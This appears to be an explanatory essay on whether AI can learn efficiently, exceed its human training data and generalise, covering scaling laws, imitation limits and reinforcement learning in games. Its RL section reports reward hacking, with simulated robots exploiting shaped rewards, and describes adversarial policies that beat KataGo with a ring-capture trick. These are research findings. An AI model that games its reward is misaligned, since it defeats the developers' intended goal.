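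Driving is the usual example of how much more data AI uses than people do to learn a skill. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

These comparisons vary in quality. The pretraining ratio is so large that any reasonable way of counting words would lead to the same conclusion. The claim about experts is based on job advertisements, and developers presumably keep hiring until a model is reliable enough to sell, which may take many more examples than learning the basics. The driving comparison is the least fair because the model has to be small enough to run on the car's computer, and small models need more data.

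### Whether a larger model would close the gap

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from the same text, so a model with 20 times or a few hundred times as many parameters might learn as efficiently as a person. Patel responds to this idea with a calculation from the Chinchilla formula, but he gives only the result.

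Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of computation between parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ in the best way. Raising either by 1% costs the same, so at the best split both must lower the loss by the same amount. This means that

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The part of the loss that lies above the floor is therefore

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

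Now let the model grow without limit. The term for model size disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text $D_\infty$, for which $B/D_\infty^{\beta}$ equals the right-hand side above. Solving for the saving gives

$$\frac{D}{D_\infty} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5.$$

With Epoch AI's 2024 refit of the constants, infinite model size reduces the text needed by a factor of 7.1, which Patel rounds to about ten. If models need 50,000 times as much text as people, an infinitely large model would still need about 6,000 times as much.

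By the same algebra, a model with unlimited parameters, trained on the same text, would match a balanced model trained with about 50 times the original computation. Epoch AI gets a similar result, finding that larger models can provide gains equivalent to up to about 100 times the computation before they plateau.

Patel adds that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true of the published fits but not of the formula in general. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be about a thousandfold. More importantly, the formula describes models that read their text once, with ordinary settings, so the calculation is weak evidence about better training methods. Xu and colleagues report that a formula that adds the two terms fits badly when text repeats. Kim and colleagues found that with heavy weight decay the exponent for model size rose from Chinchilla's 0.34 to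 1.02, so models approached their limit much faster as they grew.

Still, the known improvements combined are not enough. Multiplying the 16-fold limit on repetition by 8.5 for infinite model size and by 5.17 for weight decay and ensembles gives about 700. That figure is too high because the savings overlap, and it still falls short of 50,000 by a factor of 70. Kim and colleagues' models were also, by coincidence, trained on about as many words as Patel's young adult has encountered. Their estimated best loss of 3.17 is equivalent to choosing among 24 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for Chinchilla, though the two losses were measured on different texts. Patel's conclusion that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether" seems right for current training methods.

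### Whether the comparison is fair

One common reply is that evolution did the pretraining for people. Patel answers that the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold the result, since a frontier model takes up terabytes. (Its three billion letters at two bits each come to less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution more likely supplied the settings and goals of learning, and that people still do the equivalent of training during their lives.

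But even a small amount of inherited information could guide a learner well enough to save it a lot of data. People depend on prior knowledge, whether inborn or learned. When researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game, such as ladders and monsters, the time players needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty.

Patel's second answer is that evolution can't explain how much data a model needs to learn each further skill. He says a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. Whether this is right depends on what counts as learning. A pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example in its prompt, or a piece of software after reading its documentation. By this measure it needs about as little data as a person. But it loses what it learned once the material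 leaves the prompt, while a person keeps the skill and builds on it.

Others object that Patel's 200 million words leave out what a child sees, hears and touches. He accepts that the senses might add the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Another way of counting gives the child more data than the model. The eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, which over twelve years of waking life comes to about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Most of it is repetitive, though, and Patel points out that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer words than his estimate. So the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people efficient learners, although a blind child still has touch and hearing, and a model trained only on text has neither.

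The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, formerly of DeepMind, suggested to the publication Transformer that people may be better than AI at learning what matters in the human world, rather than at learning in general. An inborn talent for recognising faces, for instance, is little use for predicting how a protein folds.

Machines can also learn from little data when engineers design them to. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan its moves. After the equivalent of two hours' play, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games, but it did very badly on some that require long exploration. Like ensembles, it saves data by using more computation per example. Part of the gap in data use exists because developers of language models had little reason to do the same while fresh text was plentiful.

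All this narrows the gap, though nobody has measured well by how much. It doesn't show that any current method could give a model an adult's general competence from as much experience as an adult has had, so the claim that machines learn inefficiently still stands.

### Whether waste prevents generality

General autonomous AI is defined by its ability to do most kinds of human work, and it doesn't have to learn that work from little data. Patel himself points out that if a person had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training. A company can train a model this way because it pays once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Common office tasks also recur often enough for developers to collect examples of them in advance.

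Inefficient use of data would prevent generality only if enough work involved things that nobody can collect examples of in advance. Some work clearly does. For example, therapists rarely record their sessions, companies negotiate in private, and a factory may have a machine that appears in no manual or video. Other work changes while people are doing it, as when a competitor tries a new strategy. A system that needs thousands of examples will do badly in such cases unless it can do the work using only what fits in its prompt.

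Patel thinks that how much work involves problems far from the training data is a question about jobs more than about AI research, and that the amount varies between jobs. He says software engineering regularly involves such problems, even though it is usually near the top of lists of jobs that AI will take over. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI will make them more productive. He says AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. AI's need for so many examples is a good reason to expect uneven progress, with fields that have plenty of examples well ahead of the rest. It would rule out general autonomous AI only if most fields contained so much unfamiliar work that neither training in advance nor learning from the prompt would be enough, and neither Patel's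 figures nor the scaling experiments show that they do.

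## Whether a model trained on human examples can exceed humans

The imitation ceiling is the argument that a model trained on human examples can't exceed the humans who made them. Even if developers had all the data they needed and the model copied human behaviour perfectly, it would copy the mistakes too. This is mainly an objection to superintelligence. A model that perfectly copied competent people at work would already be general autonomous AI, so a critic who wants to rule that out too has to show that the copy would be worse than the people it was trained on.

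### The ceiling as a theorem

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a precise version. Suppose there are $k$ experts, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. An expert picked at random answers each question in the training data. A perfectly trained model then reproduces the average of the experts,

$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x).$$

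If $R(f)$ is the average score of answers drawn from $f$, it follows that

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

The model does as well as the average expert, so it usually does worse than the best one. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and that the model gives each answer with exactly the probability it predicts for that answer.

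David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, make a looser and broader claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't, on its own, produce superhuman ability in many important fields. New theorems and technologies are, by definition, missing from human data. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton add that rewards based on human judgment bring back this limit, because raters give low marks to good ideas they don't recognise as good.

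Sutton goes further in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He says language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, they have no goal, so there is no right thing for them to say and nothing for them to improve towards. Patel replies that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and RL can build on those. Sutton rejects this too, arguing that methods built on human knowledge have always eventually lost out to methods that learn from experience.

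According to The Decoder, LeCun grants that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form. But he objects that they don't understand physical reality and that their mistakes accumulate because they produce text one token at a time.

### How errors compound

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to build a self-driving car is behaviour cloning, which trains a model on recordings of human drivers to predict what they did. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings show little driving near the edge. If the model drifts there, it is likely to make another mistake.

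Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, recount. Let a task have $T$ steps worth up to one point each, and let the copy err with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on course. In the worst case, a mistake at step $t$ costs that point and every later one. The expected loss is then at most

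$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is of order $\varepsilon T^2$. With one error per 10,000 steps, the bound is about half a point on a 100-step task and 50 points on a 1,000-step task. Making the task ten times longer makes the possible loss a hundred times larger.

LeCun's argument that language models are doomed likewise assumes that no mistake is ever repaired. It puts the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct at $(1-e)^n$, where $e$ is the error rate per token. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that treating the errors as independent is a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself instead. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra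 but treats its fit to real systems as an empirical question: if a formula that allows for recovery fits a system better, LeCun's is the wrong model of that system.

The expected loss is much smaller if the copy can recover from mistakes. If a mistake loses at most $\mu$ points before the copy is back on course, and the copy errs no more often when it is off course, the expected loss is at most about $\mu\varepsilon T$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The usual way to teach recovery is to let the copy act and have the expert say what to do in the situations that result. Language models can learn something similar without a human expert. Patel pointed out to Sutton that a model working on a mathematics problem will often notice that its approach is wrong and start again. The Qwen3 models that stayed accurate after a record full of wrong totals are better evidence,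 but they had learned their step-by-step reasoning through RL, so they don't show that imitation alone is enough.

(Another response is to stop generating text token by token. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) describes models that give one score to a whole sequence, so that there are no steps at which errors could compound. The drawback is that turning such scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible sequence, which is far too many to compute.)

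Foster and colleagues found that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic even without lessons in recovery. It is tight for a copy trained to minimise the number of wrong actions. Language models instead minimise the log loss, the $-\ln p$ penalty used in pretraining. For $n$ demonstrations by an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the two guarantees on the copy's shortfall are roughly

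$$\text{old: } \frac{R\,T\,\log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{log loss: } \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the highest possible total score and $|\Pi|$ is the number of strategies the model could represent. With one point per step, $R = T$, so the shortfall grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. The result requires that the expert's strategy is among those the model can represent. It also requires that the model doesn't have to learn each step separately, which is true of language models because they use the same parameters at every step.

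In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall, measured as a share of the possible score, didn't grow with the length of the task. Results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut. If the expert behaves partly at random, as people do when they write, a quadratic loss is possible again unless mistakes are fairly easy to recover from. So compounding error is a real risk for long tasks, but imitation leads to it only under particular conditions. These guarantees also only limit how far the copy falls short of the expert, and don't help it do better.

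### Why predicting a text can take more skill than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that the supposed ceiling at human ability comes from misunderstanding the training task. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply primes, which is easy, but a model predicting the factors from the product must factor it, which is very hard for large numbers. Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. A scientist writing a results section records what happened in an experiment and didn't need to foresee it. A writer may revise an essay for days, while the model has a fixed amount of computation for each token.

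Yudkowsky also uses human error as an example. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing the right answer, or at least a good deal about how that person goes wrong. He compares a model that can do this to an actress playing a character less intelligent than herself. The character's mistakes are not evidence that the actress would make them.

This is a good argument about the task. Lower loss is possible well beyond human ability, so training keeps rewarding improvement after the model reaches the level of the people who wrote the text. Commenters on the post pointed out that the argument implies little about the trained model. The best possible loss doesn't tell us what loss a particular system will reach, which depends on its design and training. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't learn to factor large numbers. He also thinks it would be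 surprising if models trained on such a task ended up thinking as humans do, but some commenters thought this conclusion went beyond the argument. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that next-token prediction describes how a model was trained but describes poorly what it has become.

A second gap is between what a model can predict and what it will write. If a model has learned exactly how a careless student makes mistakes, and someone asks it to continue that student's homework, its best prediction is more careless homework. To get better work, a user has to change the prompt, change how the program picks from the model's predictions, or train the model further with a different objective.

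Yudkowsky's argument is still compatible with the theorem, because the theorem allows an expert's answer to depend on anything the expert knew. The person who listed the primes knew the factors in advance, and so counts as an expert at factoring. The ceiling is therefore what people can do with their notes, instruments and days of revision. A model that reached that ceiling from the prompt alone would do far better than the same people given only the prompt.

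Sutton's claim that text contains only what people would say is too strong, because text also records the outcomes of many experiments and predictions. But a model in pretraining can't choose the next experiment, and if nobody has tested an idea, reading more text won't show whether it works.

### Chess models that outplay their examples

The theorem's other loophole is in how a program picks from the model's predictions. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls this. In its usual form, the program replaces each probability $p_i$ with

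$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the probabilities don't change. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely move.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with chess, drawing on about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the written record of the games, character by character, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models never saw a board or the rules. The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

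| Highest player rating in the training games | Result at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear gain over the best players |

Weak players often choose reasonable moves and then blunder, but they don't all blunder in the same way. The most likely move is in effect the winner of a vote among them, which filters out individual blunders. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from a position by only 2.15 percentage points on average. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where this avoided a serious mistake. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

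The researchers think the effect vanished at 1500 because stronger players are more alike. Random mistakes may roughly account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the stronger players' moves were indeed less varied. This explanation is plausible, but the two successful models also ended up at about 1500, the rating that the third couldn't pass, so that might simply be the highest rating small models can reach without seeing the board.

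Lower temperatures also improved the answers of several language models on a reading comprehension test, so the effect isn't limited to chess. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of a threat from superintelligence. They write that removing errors isn't a sign that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

If many experts each answer 60% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent, a model that copies them at temperature 1 is also right 60% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it gives the experts' most common answer. Even if every question has only two possible answers, so that all the experts who are wrong give the same answer, a majority of 11 experts is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. With enough experts, the model is almost always right, even though each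 expert is still right only 60% of the time.

Now suppose most of the experts share a misconception that affects a quarter of the questions. Each expert is right 15% of the time on those questions and 75% of the time on the rest, so their average is still 60% ($0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.6$). With enough experts, voting raises the score to 75%, but no further, because it lowers the score on the affected questions from 15% to zero. If the experts all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't change the score.

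In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the benefit of voting "skill denoising" and add two other ways a model can beat every expert it learned from. They tested all three on a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that the model couldn't already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with their own true and false beliefs, wrote the training text. In the denoising test, a model trained on experts who each knew only 20% of the facts got over 80% right, provided there were 100 experts.

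*Skill selection* works even when people outside a field share the same misconceptions. It depends on people writing more about what they know, as lawyers do about law. This breaks the theorem's assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ answers question $x$ and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ comes from $a$. In words, whoever answers a question more often should tend to be the one who answers it better. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy when each expert knew 10% of the facts, or even 1%, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects. This is probably the main reason a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law.

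*Skill generalization* is combining what different people know into an answer that none of them could give. One expert might know who composed a song, and another where that composer was born. A model with a billion parameters had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of such combined questions correctly. Guessing based on which names occur together scored 20%. Varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. Having the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

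All three effects need diverse sources, and the last is by far the weakest in these tests. Critics also have the most reason to worry about it, because much research consists of combining results from fields whose experts don't read each other's work. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out skill discovery, where a model acquires an ability that isn't in the data even in pieces.

### What self-play added in Go

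Go provides the clearest example of discovery. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's neural network to predict the moves in human experts' games. The network played respectably, but far below professional level. It then played against versions of itself, and RL made winning moves more likely. DeepMind trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. The complete system, which beat Lee Sedol, used both networks in a search program that explored promising continuations before choosing a move.

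AlphaGo Zero, its successor, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. A search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network was then trained to predict them. That step is supervised learning too, but the training targets came from the search and the final result of each game instead of from humans. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

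*Limits to Learning* notes that AlphaGo Zero surpassed in days what people had learned about Go over centuries, and attributes this to the practically unlimited data that self-play provides. It predicts no such leap in the wider world, where a system has to collect data by trying things. AlphaZero, a later version that also learned chess, found strategies that Silver and Sutton call fundamentally new, and human players have since changed how they play.

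This supports Sutton's view that human examples can be unnecessary, but only where a beginner's random attempts produce a useful score. Even random play in Go produces a winner, whereas random text almost never contains a correct proof, so a system that learns to prove theorems benefits from starting with human examples. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through RL, with a program checking each one. It performed at medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel's view that imitation is a foundation for RL fits this case better than Sutton's view does.

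Supervised learning alone can therefore take a model past every individual in its data by removing scattered errors, by drawing on the right specialist for each question and, less reliably, by combining what specialists know. It can also exceed people where the answers come from the world rather than from human opinion, as when a model learns to forecast the weather from weather records. But it can't find out whether an untried idea works. That requires producing candidates and testing them, using either search with a reliable check or a reward. The imitation ceiling is real for methods and discoveries that nobody has recorded, but a model could stay below it and still be better than any one person at most existing work.

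## Why reinforcement learning succeeded first in games

In RL, the learner can test an untried idea by acting on it and receiving a score. Before language models, RL's best-known successes were in games, from Atari and Go to Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and critics infer that it works only in narrow settings. Games do suit RL unusually well because of how the training works.

### The loop

Researchers call the program in training an *agent*. Training repeats four steps:

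1. State: the agent observes its environment, for example the position on a Go board.
2. Action: its *policy*, a neural network with parameters $\theta$, gives each possible action a probability, and the agent picks one accordingly.
3. Reward: the environment changes and returns a number. In Go this is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
4. Update: the training program adjusts $\theta$ so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely.

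The aim is the highest expected total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less. If $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy gives action $a$ in state $s$, one of the simplest update rules is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

Here $G$ is the total reward that followed action $a$ in state $s$, $b$ is the usual total from that state, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action more likely. If $G$ is below $b$, $\theta$ moves the opposite way and the action becomes less likely.

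In reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't show which action led to it. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, and after a win, training makes most of the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. The link between bad moves and losses emerges only over many games. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compares this to learning your first board game from a friend who tells you the legal moves but not how to score. After thousands of games, you might barely win one.

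RL therefore needs four things. The score has to measure what the developer wants, because nothing else enters the update. The agent has to be able to run many trials, because it takes many to tell good actions from lucky ones. It has to succeed sometimes at the start, because $G-b$ is zero if every attempt earns the same score. The environment where people use the agent has to resemble the one where it trained, because it has learned only from the states it reached in training. Go meets all four conditions. Winning is the whole aim, a computer can play millions of games, somebody wins even when both sides play at random, and tournaments have the same rules as training.

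### Twenty right choices in a row

Suppose a task has 20 steps with four options each, and the agent earns a reward only if every choice is right. Choosing at random, it succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1.1\times 10^{12}},$$

or about once in a trillion attempts. At a million attempts a second, the first success would take about 13 days on average. With 40 steps it would take 38 billion years. Until then every attempt scores zero and the agent learns nothing. Faster computers hardly help, since each added step makes the wait four times longer.

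If the agent instead earned a point for each right choice, and remembered which choices were right, it would need about four tries per step, or 80 in all. Researchers call such intermediate points a *shaped* reward. Learning from human examples first also helps: an agent that has learned to choose correctly 80% of the time gets all 20 steps right about once in 87 attempts. In competitive games, self-play solves the problem without either aid, because a beginner who plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time.

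### What the game systems cost

DeepMind's DQN, the first well-known Atari agent, learned from screen pixels and trained a separate network for each game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) traces how much play such agents needed before their median score over 57 games matched a human's. The 2015 version of DQN did not reach that level even after 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play per game. A 2017 successor needed 70 million frames, and Rainbow, which combined several improvements, needed 18 million, or 83 hours. Most people pick up these games in minutes. EfficientZero V2 later needed only about two hours on many games, so the long training times were partly due to the early algorithms.

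Dota 2 is much harder than Atari. Two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes and see only part of the map. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, took about 20,000 actions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that a reward for winning alone would have been too sparse, so OpenAI added points for things like collecting resources. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0.

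By then it had played for ten months of real time and, by OpenAI's count, about 45,000 years of game time. A professional with 20,000 hours of practice has played the equivalent of a little over two years nonstop, so the agent needed roughly 20,000 times as much practice. Training the system, which could play only one game, took about 770 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at $10^{15}$ operations a second), or about a ninth of the computation that the usual formula gives for Chinchilla.

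OpenAI Five couldn't play the whole game of Dota 2. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought its items. When the publisher changed the rules or the researchers changed the network, the researchers used a process they called "surgery" to fit the old parameters into a new network instead of restarting training. They did this about every two weeks.

OpenAI then let the public play against the agent for four days, partly to see whether anyone could find a weakness. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games.

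DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating human games. According to The Register (2019), the version trained only by imitation ranked in the top 16% of human players. RL raised the final version to the top 0.15% on average. The RL stage lasted 44 days and took place in a league, which *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes as a diverse set of strategies and counter-strategies that kept adapting. Each agent in training played 16,000 matches at once, according to a passage from the paper quoted by gwern, an independent writer. DeepMind (2019) says AlphaStar played its ranked games on the same maps and under the same conditions as people.

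### Irpan's critique

Irpan worked on RL at Google when he wrote his essay. Whenever someone asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he said it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. His first complaint was how much experience RL needs, but he had others.

Even with a sensible reward, agents often settled into bad habits. One simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for moving forward quickly, learned to flip onto its back and travel that way. Irpan guesses that falling forward scored better than standing still, that flipping scored even better, and that by then it was easier to wriggle along than to learn to stand up and run. Shaped rewards also caused problems. A robot arm rewarded for the height of a red block's underside tipped the block over instead of lifting it.

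Training was also unreliable to a degree rare in supervised learning. On one of the simplest tasks, balancing a pendulum, three of ten runs failed even though the runs differed only in their random numbers. Irpan also cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), in which Henderson and colleagues found that multiplying the reward by a constant could change performance significantly.

Other methods often did better than deep RL. A planning program with access to the physics simulator could control simulated robots similar to those trained with deep RL, in nearly real time on 2012 hardware and without any training. Irpan looked for practical uses of deep RL and found two, both at Google: saving power in data centres and designing neural networks automatically.

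Irpan expected RL to work eventually and suggested several ways to get there, including training with supervised learning first and using RL only as a finishing step. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems, and listed methods for each. But Irpan's complaint was that no single method handled all of them reliably, and a list of separate methods doesn't answer that. His suggestion to use RL as a finishing step is roughly how developers now train language models. The essay is strong evidence that RL from scratch was hard to use in 2018, but only weak evidence of a limit on RL in general.

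### New levels and unfamiliar opponents

An agent can master a game without learning anything that carries over to a slightly different one. To measure this, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels, so that agents can train on some levels and then try others. In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones. Closing the gap required training on as many as 10,000 levels.

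In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, much as they do in Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order and included new levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game.

This is good evidence that high scores can come from memorising, but the same experiments count against a fixed limit on generalisation. Agents generalised better when they had more varied levels or larger networks. In many games, adding variety past a certain point also raised their scores on the training levels. Progress has been slow, though. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant gaps between standard algorithms' scores on training and test levels in all 16 games.

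Reinforcement learning left weaknesses even in Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The second program won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman, even though the second program loses to human amateurs.

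The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games, and he won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

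KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. That stopped the original attacker, but after more training the attacker was again winning 47% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The other replaced the usual network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. All results below come from ring attacks.

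| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond the Board* reports that giving the December 2023 version of KataGo 16 times as much search cut the attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness in that version, getting it to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

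Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem is self-play. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never explore positions those copies wouldn't steer towards. Training against a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, might make it more robust, but they didn't test this.

KataGo is still superhuman against anyone who plays normally, but the attacks show that a system this strong can make a mistake that novices can easily learn to avoid. For general autonomous AI, this matters most where someone has a reason to look for such mistakes. People have blind spots too, but a person who loses this way can learn from it before the next game, while KataGo's developer has to retrain it.

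### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued against the narrowness claim, proposing that an agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough environment will develop the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that has to find food all year, for instance, needs perception, movement and memory, and nobody has to specify a separate goal for each. downes.ca's *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) summarises a reply by the AI journalist Ben Dickson in TechTalks, which describes a trade-off between the complexity of the environment, the design of the reward and the design of the agent, so that developers who simplify one have to put more work into the others.

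The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the 20-step task, the reward at the end is enough in principle, because an agent can maximise it only by getting every step right. But training an agent from nothing on that reward isn't feasible. Silver and his colleagues themselves made no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Evolution is the usual example of a simple criterion that produced general intelligence, but it took billions of years and an immense number of organisms.

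The environment also limits what a reward can teach. Nothing in Go rewards learning to speak, however long the training lasts. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that every fixed simulator has this problem, even one with many adjustable settings, because it contains only the kinds of situation its designers put in. A virtual assistant trained in a fixed simulator to book taxis and buy products, they say, would soon be out of date as the world changed. They conclude that a system has to keep looking for new tasks just beyond its present ability, in supervised learning as much as in RL.

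So even a sufficient reward doesn't guarantee that training will work. But the critics' conclusion also assumes that nothing can supply the head start or the variety that RL lacks when it begins from scratch. AlphaStar got its head start from human games, and pretraining can give a language model a much broader one.

### Training in simulated worlds

DeepMind has been trying to supply this variety since at least 2021, when it built XLand, a simulated world of generated tasks. Agents trained there learned to cope with unfamiliar games such as hide-and-seek. AdA, a 2023 successor, was also trained to adapt. Given a new XLand task, it could experiment and improve over a few attempts, about as quickly as people do, without any change to its parameters. These were advances over Atari agents, which start from scratch in each game, but all the tasks shared XLand's physics and limited set of objects.

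DeepMind's Genie models go further by generating the world itself from a prompt, frame by frame. Genie 2, from December 2024, could sustain a world for up to 20 seconds, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Genie 3, from August 2025, can sustain one for several minutes. Its developers wrote in a blog post, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), that inaccuracies tend to build up over time in worlds generated this way, and that the model's visual memory reaches back about a minute. Agents can also perform only a restricted set of actions, and worlds with several agents aren't yet reliable, according to The Decoder. An agent can't practise a day's work in a world that lasts a few minutes, but it can practise shorter skills. Waymo adapted Genie 3 into a simulator for self-driving cars in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie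 (world model)*.

Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then did all its RL inside that model. Finding diamonds in the real game takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did it without ever having practised there, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

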